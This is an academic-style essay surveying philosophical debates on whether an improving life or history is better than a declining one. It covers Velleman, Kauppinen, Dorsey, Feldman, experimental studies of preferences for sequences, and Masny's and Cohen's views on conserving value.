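Velleman compares several pairs of lives. In one pair, a politician toils for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires young. Suppose that he is equally well off at every moment in both lives. The election victory rewards his struggles and shows that they were a good investment, whereas if he wins the lottery, they turn out to have been unnecessary. Velleman therefore thinks the victory can contribute more to the value of his life than the lottery win.

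The same holds for misfortune. People think it important to learn from a personal tragedy, but on the additive view, an equally valuable lesson from an encyclopedia would offset the loss just as well. Velleman denies that the tragedy gains extra value as a means to the lesson. If means added value on top of their ends, he argues, we would have reason to pursue everything by the longest possible route. In his view, learning from a misfortune changes what it means in the person's life. It hurt just as much when it happened, but it now has a place in how the person developed. He says that this redeems the misfortune, whereas the encyclopedia would only compensate for it.

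We are likely to repeat our own mistakes, so lessons from them may be more useful. But people also value learning from freak accidents and grave illnesses that nobody expects to recur.

Velleman's best-known example compares two lives that each include ten years of a troubled marriage. In the first, you then divorce and immediately remarry happily. In the second, the troubled marriage becomes happy. You regard the ten years as a dead loss in the first life and as the foundation of your happiness in the second. If the troubled years score 3 each and the next thirty score 8 each, both lives total 270 and have identical curves. Velleman thinks the second life may still be better, because your efforts to repair the marriage paid off.

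The marriages show that Velleman doesn't defend the rising curve, though people who know only the uphill and downhill lives can easily think he does. On his account, even the full curve of a person's well-being doesn't determine how good the life was. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter held that two lives of equal length must be equally good if the people living them were equally well off at every time. Velleman answers "Surely not", since one person's later good fortune might have redeemed earlier suffering while the other's did not. Slope still matters somewhat to him, because the meaning of a success depends partly on whether it comes before or after hardship. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, therefore classifies him as a hybrid theorist, who counts both the order of good and bad times and the relations between events.

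A curve leaves out the same sort of information as Nozick's tables of incomes. It shows how much a person had and when, but not how one thing led to another. Velleman makes a similar comparison with distributive justice. Some people think the justice of a distribution depends only on the proportions among the shares, while others think it also depends on whether people deserve them. Velleman thinks the value of a life is like justice on the second view, so it can't be calculated from amounts and dates alone.

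Velleman argues that the difference between the two lives isn't just that one satisfies your desire for your first marriage to succeed. He imagines that all through those ten years you had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending now satisfies one of your old desires and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which the first marriage works, because you had struggled for that one. He values "efforts rewarded rather than efforts wasted".

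Velleman's description of the case, however, partly explains why the life with the lasting marriage seems better. You regard the troubled years as a foundation in that life and a dead loss in the other, and people who think of their past in such different ways rarely feel equally good about it. If readers picture the remarried person as occasionally bitter, they are no longer comparing lives with equal well-being at every point. Velleman also concedes that a failed first marriage could teach lessons that help the second succeed, in which case the early years would not be a dead loss. He cares whether the bad years led to something, not whether the couple stayed together.

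### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

Besides reactions to examples, Velleman offers a theoretical argument for why we should expect that how good a whole life is isn't determined by how well the person is doing at each moment. It begins with the point that the value of a thing depends on what else you have. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, because the second adds less when you already have the first. An egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two would be separately.

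We sometimes ignore these interactions on purpose. When we judge how well off someone is financially, we leave aside how their health affects what they can do with their money. So we can't add up someone's financial, physical and emotional well-being to get their overall well-being, because the sum leaves out how these kinds of well-being affect each other. Velleman compares this to judging how unusual a person is. Someone with red hair and a hot temper isn't doubly unusual if the two often go together.

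Velleman argues that momentary well-being is a restricted assessment of the same kind. It covers only a person's circumstances at the time, not how they interact with earlier and later events. Nobody says that a man who dies in the middle of ambitious projects was faring worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions that would go unfulfilled. Nor does a happy adulthood make a painful childhood less painful. Since the assessments of different moments all leave out these interactions, adding them up needn't give the value of the life. This explains how the additive view could fail, but doesn't show that it does, because the interactions might make no difference. Velleman still depends on cases like the marriages for evidence that they do. He accepts that the sum would be right for one kind of life, that of someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death.

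A critic may agree that the sum fails and conclude that only the value of the whole life is real, so that how well you are doing today is just today's share of it. Velleman would accept this reasoning about money. If what is good for your finances is bad for you overall, the financial judgement has no authority of its own. But he thinks momentary well-being is different. People can choose whether to look at their lives as accountants would, but they can't avoid living one moment at a time. They also see their lives as wholes. What is good for a creature depends on the point of view it occupies, and people occupy both. Velleman therefore thinks there are two kinds of value for a person, the value of a moment and the value of a life, and that neither can be calculated from the other.

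Some who share Velleman's interest in stories, including Kauppinen, reject this division and think later events can change how well off a person was at the time. Velleman's own view bears on prudence, which philosophers have usually taken to require giving equal weight to present and future goods. He suggests that someone could do this perfectly and still be imprudent, by giving no thought to what kind of life the goods would make up.

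### Animals and death

This account of value implies, surprisingly, that a cow can fare well or badly at particular moments but that its life as a whole is neither good nor bad for it. Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as existing over time, and so cannot care about one sequence of experiences more than another. He also holds that nothing can be intrinsically good for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it. The cow's good and bad moments therefore do not add up to any total value, not even zero.

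Velleman therefore argues that death can't harm a cow. Being dead isn't bad for the cow at any moment, because by then it no longer exists. An early death also can't make the cow's life as a whole worse for it, because its life as a whole has no value for it. People can care about how their lives go as a whole, so an early death can harm them. Velleman considers it a strength of his account that it explains why killing a person seems worse than killing an animal.

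Velleman's claim that no sequence of moments can be better for a cow than another has the unattractive implication that a year of pain is no worse for the cow than an hour of pain followed by a comfortable year. Velleman can say that the year contains many more bad moments, each bad for the cow when it happens. But he refuses to combine them, because he thinks any way of combining them, even counting two equally bad moments as twice as bad as one, would have no basis in the cow's point of view. Yet we don't need to know exactly how much worse the year is to be confident that it is worse. One can accept his account of human lives and still think that the value of a cow's moments adds up.

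He concludes that a person's decision about when to die shouldn't depend only on whether the remaining days would be good or bad. It is more like deciding how to end a story. A patient may rationally be willing to die with a few good weeks left, or want to live on even though only hardship lies ahead, because either choice may give their life a better ending.

### Slote's weights

Slote explains why the uphill politician is more fortunate without appealing to stories. He thinks we can assess a life by adding up its periods, as long as we give some of them more weight. According to Guy Fletcher's summary in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Slote holds that well-being in childhood and old age counts for less than well-being in the prime of life, when a person is fully developed. A schoolboy's glories and an old man's shuffleboard victories may matter greatly to them at the time but make little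 difference to how good their lives are.

Giving the prime more weight doesn't always favour the uphill life. If the prime is middle age and counts double, the uphill life in the table scores 26 and the downhill life 24. If early adulthood counts double instead, the scores are reversed. If both count double, each life scores 30. Slote's remarks about late goods counting more would favour the uphill life more reliably, but Velleman's politician is a counterexample to them, because he didn't care when his good decade came.

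Velleman has another explanation of why middle age seems so important. By then a person's past is fixed, and only a few ways of continuing it would make a good life, whereas almost any childhood could be the start of one. People therefore plan their prime with special care, and it is easy to mistake this care for a belief that those years are worth more. Adrian Piper suggests more simply, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, that we may take mature successes more seriously because they come from fully developed abilities. If human abilities peaked between ages two and five, as dogs' do, we might care most about what we achieved then.

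Slote's weights also imply that enough of one good can make up for any lack of another. However little childhood happiness counts, a sufficiently happy childhood would compensate for a ruined middle age. Velleman thinks some bad turns in a life may be impossible to make up for in this way. He sees some wisdom in the story of Solon, the Athenian statesman who wouldn't call the rich king Croesus happy before knowing how his life would end.

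### What makes a life story good

Velleman says that stories matter but gives only examples of good ones. Kauppinen tries to supply a theory. Stories, he argues, are about people pursuing goals, so an event belongs to someone's story if it helps or hinders a goal of theirs. He is concerned with how the events are actually related, and not with any story the person tells about them. His formula for how much an event adds to the value of a person's life story is

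narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which success is deserved.

Kauppinen uses "desert" to mean that success came from the person's own abilities, such as intelligence and self-control, more than from luck. A rice harvest adds much more to the life story of a farmer who worked day and night for it than to that of a farmer who got the same harvest by leaving a sack of grain for the ducks to spread. The value of the goal matters too, since a lifetime of successfully counting blades of grass is still wasted. Because the formula multiplies the factors, an event adds nothing if any of them is zero. Kauppinen doesn't claim that anyone could measure the factors exactly, and offers the formula only as a rough guide.

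The formula explains why repairing the marriage is better. The counselling and painful arguments helped to produce the later happiness, which also owed less to the luck of meeting someone compatible. The formula also explains why the uphill politician's life is better, if his early struggles contributed to his success. If they contributed nothing, and didn't make the success more deserved, Kauppinen sees no reason to prefer his life. Dale Dorsey's *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015) similarly argues that an upward slope is only a sign that the events of a life are related in valuable ways.

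Nobody should seek out hardship just to overcome it. Kauppinen thinks that, other things being equal, a life that goes well throughout is better than one with periods of failure, even if it makes a less interesting story.

Rosati (2010), in *Narrative and Personal Good*, finds it plausible that a life's value depends on how its parts are related, but doubts that talk of stories adds anything to this idea. When we say that a pianist's success means her years of study were not wasted, Rosati thinks we are only saying that she achieved something worthwhile through long effort. Rawls, who thought a good life consists in carrying out a rational plan, could explain this without mentioning narrative. Rosati suggests that stories matter in another way, by helping the people who tell them keep a sense of their own worth and direction.

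Her doubt applies well to Kauppinen's formula, which mentions goals and desert but not stories. He answers that achievement alone can't account for effort that pays off in a different pursuit, as when an alcoholic's worst years teach him to care for his family. Velleman similarly thinks that learning from a serious illness can redeem it, though no one plans to fall ill. If these cases are convincing, a good life involves more than achieving what one set out to do. A curve of well-being leaves out this extra element, just as it leaves out achievement, and that seems more important than whether we call the element narrative.

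### Improvement without a story

Kamm (2003), in *Rescuing Ivan Ilych*, disagrees with all of these explanations. She thinks improvement is good in itself, whether or not the bad times led to the good ones. Fletcher quotes her as saying that "inclines are better than declines even when redeeming the bad is held constant". Joshua Glasgow similarly holds that a fall from high to low well-being is itself bad for a person, and that a rise from low to high is itself good.

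To test this, we need lives that differ in whether they improve or decline, but not in their story. Glasgow imagines a choice between a year that begins lonely and unemployed and ends with love and a good job, and one that goes the other way. All the gains and losses are due to luck. The improving year still seems better. Kauppinen replies that we assume the person wanted love and work all along, which makes one year a story of success and the other a story of failure.

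Dorsey's test uses Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they choose while they float in a tank. One person in the machine has experiences that get steadily better, and the other has experiences that get steadily worse, with equal totals. Neither person is really doing anything, so their lives don't differ in story. Kauppinen thinks the two lives are equally good, and takes this as evidence that the slope alone has no value. Kamm could deny that the lives are equally good. Nozick could too, it seems, since his graph recorded only happiness, which can rise inside the machine as easily as outside.

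Fletcher compares two people who die young through pure misfortune. One has a deprived childhood, an ordinary youth and triumphs in early adulthood, and the other has the same stages in reverse. Fletcher thinks that the uphill life is better and that neither narrative relations nor the prime of life can explain why. He proposes that a person's well-being at the end of life counts for more than well-being at any other point. This is closer to the endpoint view, though the rest of the life still counts. A defender of narrative could reply that triumph after deprivation already sounds like a story, and could ask whether the deprivation had anything to do with the triumph.

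The hardest case for Kauppinen comes from Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and his fear gives way to joy, while another lives through the reverse. Neither man helped bring about the change. Most of us would rather live the first life, and Kauppinen agrees. He speculates that when people identify with a group, its successes and failures become part of their own stories. This may be right, but it makes the theory much harder to test, since almost any improvement could count as a success for some group. Kamm's explanation is simpler, but it faces the difficulty that the first man also leaves behind a society in which other gay people can live without fear. That is a reason to prefer his life regardless of whether it improves or declines.

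## Is the preference for improvement a mistake?

Most philosophers who discuss the uphill and downhill lives expect people to prefer the uphill one. On the additive view the two lives are equally good, so its defenders have to explain why so many people disagree. Some say people are responding, often without noticing, to something other than the order of the good and bad times. Others accept that the uphill life is better but argue that this is because its total is higher.

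### Feldman's reply

Fred Feldman, a hedonist, thinks that how well a life goes depends only on its pleasures and pains. According to the summary of his argument in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, he asks whether the people living the two lives notice which way their lives are heading. If they do, the person whose life improves will probably enjoy the improvement, and the other will regret the decline. Suppose the enjoyment adds a point to the uphill life and the regret subtracts one from the downhill life. The totals are then 21 and 19, so even the additive view ranks the uphill life higher. If neither person notices, Feldman finds it implausible that the direction made any difference to how their lives went.

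The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. The second half assumes that nothing can make a life better or worse for someone without affecting their experience. Many philosophers reject this, because they think a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off even if he never finds out.

Dorsey tests the second half with the football star O. J. Simpson, whose career ended in disgrace and prison, and an invented mirror image called J. O. Nospmis, who goes from armed robbery and prison to fame as a basketball coach. He imagines a Simpson who minds being in jail but doesn't care that he was once better off. Even so, Dorsey thinks that Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks. But many people believe Simpson was a murderer and may rate his life lower for that reason, which makes the example harder to interpret.

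Feldman thinks people who still prefer the uphill life when the totals really are equal may be confused. They may mistake their own pleasure in contemplating a life for the pleasure of living it, or mistake a life that is good for the world for one that is good for the person. He allows something close to the popular view, though. An improving life may be more worthy of pleasure than other things, in which case enjoying your own progress is better for you than an equal amount of enjoyment from something trivial. But the enjoyment is still what benefits you, so someone who improves without caring gets nothing extra. Showing that people actually make the mistakes Feldman describes would require evidence about how they reach their judgements.

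It may also be hard to imagine a downhill life fairly, since babies can't write novels or run companies. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* avoids this problem by using F. Scott Fitzgerald's character Benjamin Button, who is born old and ages backwards. One version of Button ages normally and scores 2 in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. The other goes through the same stages in reverse. Both lives total 52, and the backwards Button can be a great actor at the start and lose interest in acting as he grows younger. He can't spend decades working towards that early success, but a life of teaching or quiet contemplation doesn't need a long build-up. This description makes it easier to believe that the two lives are equally good.

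### Better things still to come

Another explanation is that people care more about their future than about their past. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most of us in his place would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday, even though that means more pain in total.

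This bias towards the future favours the uphill life. Halfway through the two lives in the earlier table, the uphill person has 14 points still to come and the downhill person has only 6. Anyone imagining themselves at that point would rather be the uphill person, and the same is true at every point between birth and death.

But a person can want a better future without caring whether their life forms a rising line. Suppose the downhill person could stay at 6 from the midpoint onwards instead of sliding to 4 and 2. They would choose to stay at 6, though their life would then fall and level off. They would do better still with the uphill person's remaining years, which would give them stages of 8, 6, 6 and 8, a total of 28. The uphill person, given the downhill person's remaining years, would have stages of 2, 4, 4 and 2, a total of 12. So at any moment it makes sense to want the uphill person's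 future, even if slopes have no value.

A defender of the pattern view can answer that people still prefer improvement when nobody's future is at stake. People compare the completed lives of the dead. Someone could also compare two extinct civilisations on distant planets, and might still think better of the one that improved. A wish for good things to come can't directly explain that judgement, but it may influence it indirectly. People often judge a life by imagining it from beginning to end, and they may share the person's hopes and fears at each stage.

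*It's Not the Slope that Matters* also challenges the judgement from outside. If a storyteller who has forgotten which way Button aged tells you that he had close relationships, got over his setbacks and was satisfied with what he achieved, you can say with some confidence that his life was good. So order can't be most of what matters, though learning it might change your estimate a little. Another example is Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", in which the narrator knows her future and accepts a path that will end in tragedy because of the good that comes first. But her path contains more good in total than the alternative, so someone who gives order a modest weight could make the same choice.

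Glasgow's view that gains are good in themselves needs a separate answer. He would say that someone who goes from 5 on Tuesday to 10 on Wednesday benefits by more than the extra 5. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* answers that someone on an upward path missed at the start exactly what someone on a downward path later loses, and has just as much reason for regret. Glasgow can reply that losing something is worse than never having had it. Many people feel this way, and the argument needs a reason to think they shouldn't.

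Glasgow himself suggests that a better slope is never worth extra pain. This makes the value of slope very small. Suppose a genie offers to replace five years of your past suffering with five happy years. It would be strange to refuse because your life would no longer slope upwards. Slope could still have some value, since five years of happiness are worth a lot. But it would be almost as strange to refuse one slightly better afternoon in a bad year long ago. If so, slope is at most a tie-breaker, and Nozick was wrong to think we should give up happiness for it.

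### What people choose in experiments

George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant. The French dinner was chosen by 86%, and 80% of those students wanted it in one month rather than two. But when these students had to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the Greek dinner first. So over a third of them wanted the French dinner sooner on its own but later when it was paired with the Greek one.

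In another of their studies, museum visitors had to plan a weekend with friends and a weekend with an abrasive aunt. About nine in ten wanted to see the aunt first when the visits were a week apart, but only about half did when they were six months apart. People seem to want improvement when they think of events as a single sequence.

Both results fit the additive view if the totals include anticipation. A month of looking forward to a French dinner is pleasant, and so is being done with the aunt. Testing whether order matters in itself requires removing these effects, which Dorsey does by stipulation. He compares two weekends with equal highs and lows. One starts with a party on Friday and ends with a hangover, and the other starts with a hangover from Thursday and ends with a party on Sunday. He thinks neither weekend is better. He says the same of two consistently successful people, one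 of whom enjoys a weekly glass of wine slightly more each year and the other slightly less. Glasgow accepts that the improving weekend is better. He could add that a small slope has only a small value, which would be easy to overlook.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students do two trials. In one, each student held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which most of them still found painful, though less so. When the researchers let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

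Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman later found the same effect in colonoscopy patients. They randomly assigned 682 patients to either an ordinary procedure or one with a short, less painful extra period at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another. The extra discomfort therefore did them some good, while the students in the cold-water study gained at most a milder memory.

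Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found something similar in judgements about whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), some people read about a fictional woman who had an extremely happy life and then died suddenly and painlessly. Others read a version in which she lived five more years that were pleasant but less happy. They rated this longer life lower, even though the extra years added to its total happiness. If her happy years scored 9 each and the later ones 6, thirty happy years would total 270, and the five extra years would raise the total to 300. People also rated a terrible life higher if it included some extra years that were bad but less terrible.

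*Valuing Environmental Outcomes* (2002) comes closest to studying judgements about societies. In it, Jeffery Guyse, Robin Keller and Thomas Eppel found that people tended to favour constant or improving sequences of environmental quality. A preference for constant quality does not support the pattern view. Someone who chooses air that gets steadily cleaner may reasonably expect it to stay clean after the last year in the question, which is a reason to care about the end state.

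These studies show that people prefer improvement and good endings, and that this preference sometimes leads them to choose badly. We can tell that the students in the cold-water study made a mistake, if they wanted to avoid pain, because one trial was just the other with more pain added. We can't check a choice between two lives with equal totals this way, because the dispute is about whether the total is the right measure, and a survey of any size wouldn't settle that.

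The studies should still make us less confident about the bare comparison of the uphill and downhill lives. If a milder ending can make people prefer more pain, a good ending could also make one of two equally good lives seem better. This doubt applies less to Velleman's two marriages, because both lives have the same curve and happy ending.

### Counting the past in the present

Someone who finds the repaired marriage better can still hold that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. Dorsey does so by denying Velleman's premise that how well you are doing at a moment depends only on what is happening then. He imagines someone who wanders by chance into a theatre full of college athletes and somehow wins the Heisman Trophy, the main award in American college football. Winning may be good for them, but it would be better for a player who had worked towards it for years.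 An event's relations to earlier and later events can therefore affect how much it adds to a person's well-being at the time.

On this account, the ten troubled years of the repaired marriage might score 4 each, because they helped to build something, while ten troubled years before a divorce and a lucky second marriage score 3 each. With thirty happy years at 8 in both cases, the totals are 280 and 270. Adding up the years now favors the repaired marriage, which Velleman thought it couldn't do.

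Dorsey also thinks it makes no difference in itself when a good event occurs. The football player John Riggins reached his peak at 33, and the baseball manager Jack McKeon won his greatest title in his seventies. Each career peaked at a time that suited it, and Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life just because it peaked later. James Brown has objected that Dorsey needs a further argument to show that a life's value is the sum of its well-being at each moment. Even if an event's relations affect well-being at the time, they might also add value directly to the whole life, which the sum would leave out.

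Another way to keep adding up the value of each moment is to count the slope itself as good or bad for a person at that moment. A happy child whose life is going to get steadily worse is already unfortunate in that respect, though still well off overall. Suppose two lives would otherwise total 20 each. If decline subtracts half a point in each of the four stages and improvement adds half a point, the downhill life totals 18 and the uphill life 22. To avoid circularity, the slope has to be that of ordinary goods such as happiness and knowledge, before the adjustment.

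Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, divide a person's well-being at a moment into three parts. The first is how good or bad the moment is taken alone. The second is retrospective and depends on what the person's past contains, whether or not they are thinking about it. The third is expectational and depends on what they expect, or could reasonably expect, to happen. In their example, a Nobel Prize winner felt anxious before the ceremony and numb during it, and was too modest to dwell on the prize afterwards. The prize brought little pleasure, yet it seems to have made the winner's life much better. On their account, this is because at each later moment the winner was someone who had earned it.

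Hersch and Weltman differ from Dorsey about whether later events can change the value of earlier ones. Suppose an athlete trains painfully for years and then loses. On Kauppinen's view, the loss lowers the value of the training, and a victory would have raised it. Hersch and Weltman think the training was worth whatever she could expect from it at the time, just as we don't blame an investment banker when a sound investment fails through bad luck. On their view, her training can make a victory better, but winning doesn't change what the training was worth.

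This has an unwelcome consequence, which they accept. Dorsey had described a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before finishing his life's work, and whose student Joan completes it. Hersch and Weltman can say that Albert's life was better because he had trained good students and could expect one of them to finish. But if a freak accident had destroyed the project after his death, they would have to say that his life was no worse for it.

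If they are right, the comparison between the uphill and downhill lives isn't a fair test of the additive view, because reversing the order of a life also changes its total. The person would have different things to look back on and forward to at every moment, and this would change how well they are doing at those moments. Two lives can still have the same total, but they will then differ in more than their order.

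### Only whole lives

Those proposals put more into each moment. Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, argues that there is no well-being at a moment, or over a year or a childhood, and that only a whole life can go well or badly for someone. He reasons that genuine well-being must be able to matter for its own sake, and that only the well-being of a whole life does. His first premise explains why a newly serviced car that is "doing well" has no well-being.

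To support the second premise, he asks what parents hope for when they look at their newborn. They want her to have a good life. They may also hope for a happy childhood, but they don't count it twice, once as part of her life and again as good for her when she was a child. An eighty-year life contains over 2.5 billion seconds, plus every longer period made up of them, so if each period counted separately, the person's fortune would be absurdly large.

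This is a good argument against adding the value of the moments to the value of the life, but the additive theorist doesn't do that. They think the value of the life is the sum of the values of its moments, as a shopping bill is the sum of its prices. It would be a mistake to pay the bill and then pay for each item, but the items still have prices. Similarly, a happy afternoon can matter for its own sake as part of a life, even though we shouldn't add its value again to the value of that life.

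Bramble has a better argument against the additive view. On that view, adding enough moments of very small pleasure and no pain to someone's life would make them as fortunate as anyone who has ever lived. Bramble finds this highly implausible, and thinks the extra moments might add nothing to the life at all. An additive theorist can accept the conclusion and reply that we can't properly imagine such large numbers. The replies about improvement don't help, because Bramble's objection doesn't depend on the order of the moments.

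### What the additive view gives up

A theorist who adopts Dorsey's approach can still hold that a history's value is the sum of its periods' values, but must give up the claim that order makes no difference. If the value of a period depends on what comes before and after it, we can't get the scores of history B (8, 5, 2) by reversing those of history A (2, 5, 8). We have to score each period again in its new place, and A might then total 16 and B 14.

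Dorsey admits that his account and Velleman's rank lives the same way. They disagree only about whether the value of a repaired marriage belongs to the moments in it or to the life as a whole, so choosing between them makes no difference to someone deciding how to live. The additive view was interesting because it implied that no rearrangement could make a life better, and Dorsey's version doesn't imply that.

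Hersch and Weltman claim to give up less. They call their view atomism, which Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, defines as the claim that we can understand something wholly through its parts and their intrinsic properties. Hersch and Weltman say that an actor's award in 2005 is better because he worked in obscurity from 1980, and that this involves only present facts, since it is true of him in 2005 that he once worked in obscurity. But if that counts as a present fact, almost any relation to the past can count as one. The order of events then affects the total just as it does for Dorsey, at least where the past is concerned.

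A hedonist such as Feldman accepts none of this, because on his view the past affects the present only through what people feel. He has to say that a repaired marriage is no better for someone than a lucky second marriage if the two lives feel equally good at every moment.

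## Does improvement make a whole history better, as it may a life?

The dispute about lives concerns what is good for the person who lives them. In a history, the people who go through the hard times are usually dead before the good times arrive, so a later improvement can't make it up to them. Many people still prefer history A (2, 5, 8) to history B (8, 5, 2), which contains the same periods in reverse order.

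The German philosopher Franz Brentano thought a process that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad, even if both contain the same amount of good. This principle, which he called the *bonum progressionis*, or good of progress, applies to both lives and histories. It is the most general form of the pattern view, and it doesn't require that anyone benefit from the progress.

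Masny imagines a god who must choose which of the two histories to set in motion. The god is outside history and has no future in it to look forward to, which helps keep the bias towards the future out of the comparison. Masny assumes that equality, knowledge, beautiful art and biodiversity contribute to how good a history is, along with well-being, so the numbers should stand for all of these. He reports that many people would have the god choose Improvement, his name for A, but he concludes that Improvement is only typically better.

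### A history is not a long life

People often talk about humanity as if it were one person growing up. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord points out that mammalian species typically survive for about a million years. If we scale that to an eighty-year life, humanity, which is roughly 200,000 years old, is sixteen and just old enough to do itself serious harm. If the comparison were exact, whatever makes an improving life better than a declining one would do the same for histories.

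James Lenman rejected the comparison in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), denying that human history has a natural narrative shape. A person grows up, reaches a prime and ages, and we know roughly how long this takes, so we can say that someone peaked early or died too young. We have no such timetable for humanity. Other mammal species typically last about a million years, but none of them could farm or leave the planet. Slote's idea that the prime of life counts for more doesn't clearly apply to history, because nobody can say when its prime is. Only his simpler idea, that later goods count for more, carries over.

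A life also has a subject, the person who lives it, while a history has no clear one. O'Brien raises this objection in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), and Velleman's account of lives makes it serious. He thought a cow's life as a whole has no value for the cow, because the cow can't see it as a whole. Humanity, as distinct from the people in it, can't see its history as a whole either. By Velleman's reasoning, no history is good or bad for humanity.

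This doesn't stop one history from being better than another. Someone who thinks a rainforest is valuable in itself accepts that a thing can be good without being good for a subject, and Masny's question is about this impersonal kind of value. But an explanation of why improvement is good for a person may not explain why it is good impersonally. Masny tries three explanations from the debate about lives and thinks all three fail.

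### Generations that never meet

For his first test, Masny borrows a world that Johann Frick invented for an essay on human extinction. Each generation lays eggs and dies before they hatch, as mayflies do, and leaves no trace. Earthquakes, storms and volcanic eruptions are common at first and then become rarer, so each generation fares better than the one before. In a second version, the disasters become more common and each generation fares worse. The first version is better on both the pattern view and the view that later goods count for more. Masny thinks the two are equally good.

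His verdict is plausible. Without memory or inheritance to connect them, the generations are like people on separate planets, and nobody thinks a row of planets is better if the happiest one is at the right-hand end. A defender of the pattern view could reply that order in time matters in a way that order in space does not. Kamm seems committed to this, since she prefers an improving life even when someone wins the lottery after a bad marriage that did nothing to cause the win. She could limit her view of histories to generations that influence one another, but she would then have to explain why histories need this connection when lives do not.

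In the next test the generations are fully connected. They share the same traditions, languages, art and science, and only the taste of their food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables start out bland and get more delicious over the centuries. In the other, they start out delicious and get blander. Masny again thinks neither history is better.

This test is less convincing. Masny says that food gives people a great deal of pleasure, so the difference in well-being between the periods could be large, but an example about bland carrots is hard to take seriously. Suppose instead that a painful disease gets milder over a thousand years in one history and more severe in the other, for natural reasons nobody can influence. Probably fewer people would be indifferent. Some of those with a preference would be imagining the later sufferers' dread, which adds to the total suffering and breaks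 the tie, but it isn't obvious that this explains the whole preference.

### Equality found and equality lost

The narrative view fits both tests. If A is better only when later generations learn from earlier mistakes or build on earlier efforts, A has no advantage where generations don't interact or where only the food changes. Masny argues against this view, beginning with two more histories.

In Found Equality, people are very unequal at first. They become more equal with each generation because they happen to discover resources that mostly help the worst off. In Lost Equality, people start out equal, but they neglect their equal relations, which gradually break down. The periods of equality and inequality are as long in one history as in the other, and the changes are too slow for anyone to notice. Nobody in Found Equality learns from a mistake or achieves a goal, so the narrative view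 gives no reason to prefer it. Masny still thinks it is better, because there is something tragic about people failing to keep the equality they had.

A narrative theorist could cover this case by adding another valuable relation to the list. Masny replies that the theory would then be a list of relations with nothing in common. It has to explain why learning from a misfortune matters when eating a delicious kale salad the day after stubbing a toe does not. Kauppinen answered that events matter when they contribute to deserved success in pursuing valuable goals. This unifies the theory, but it can't explain the preference for Found Equality, where equality comes by luck.

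However, the two histories differ in more than order. People neglect something important in Lost Equality, while people in Found Equality are merely lucky. To test the effect of order alone, we would have to make equality disappear by luck too, perhaps because a resource that had mostly helped the worst off ran out through nobody's fault. If the preference for Found Equality then weakens, neglect was responsible for much of it. Masny would welcome this result, since his theory is about neglect. But someone who thinks it unjust to let others fall behind can also explain the preference, without a theory of conservation. To show that conservation matters, Masny needs the further claim that letting equality go is worse than never having bothered to establish it.

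Masny also doubts that narrative relations work between generations at all. Velleman thought that learning from your own misfortune can redeem it. People today have learned much from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, such as how ordinary people come to do evil and what collective action can achieve. But it is implausible that these lessons cancel the badness of what the victims suffered, since the victims got nothing from them. A narrative theorist might make the weaker claim that later success gives earlier struggles a point without making them any less bad, and Masny's example doesn't refute that.

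### Reasons to keep what exists

Masny's own explanation starts from the late work of G. A. Cohen, the critic of Nozick's basketball example. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguished three ideas behind this bias. People value some things because of a special relation to them, such as a grandmother's ring. They can also value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for how much value it has. And perhaps we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape everything.

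Cohen was mainly interested in valuing particular things. If you happily destroy a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one, he thought, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. A ten-dollar bill really is a mere container for value, so there is nothing to regret if another replaces it. His bias toward keeping existing valuable things isn't absolute, and a good enough replacement can justify the loss. He admitted that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

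Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises several difficulties for Cohen. We have no reason to keep a sandcastle standing forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one is available, though both are valuable and not merely useful. Masny deals with these cases by saying that we should conserve a thing only if conserving it is a fitting response to its value and nature, which it isn't for a firework display.

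Samuel Scheffler's version of conservatism has less trouble with such cases because it starts from people's attitudes. As Nebel presents it, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, since valuing something involves being attached to it and seeing ourselves as having reasons to look after it. Nebel would limit conservatism to valuable things that can fare well or badly, and base it on concern for their good.

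Masny says that any of these versions could support his account, with slightly different results, but the differences look larger in his own central example, Lost Equality. If the people in it have stopped caring about equality, then on Scheffler's version they have no reason to keep it, so they don't fail to do anything they should. On Nebel's version, it is unclear whether a relation of equality can fare well or badly. Masny's verdict is safest on Cohen's version, where a thing's value is reason enough to keep it.

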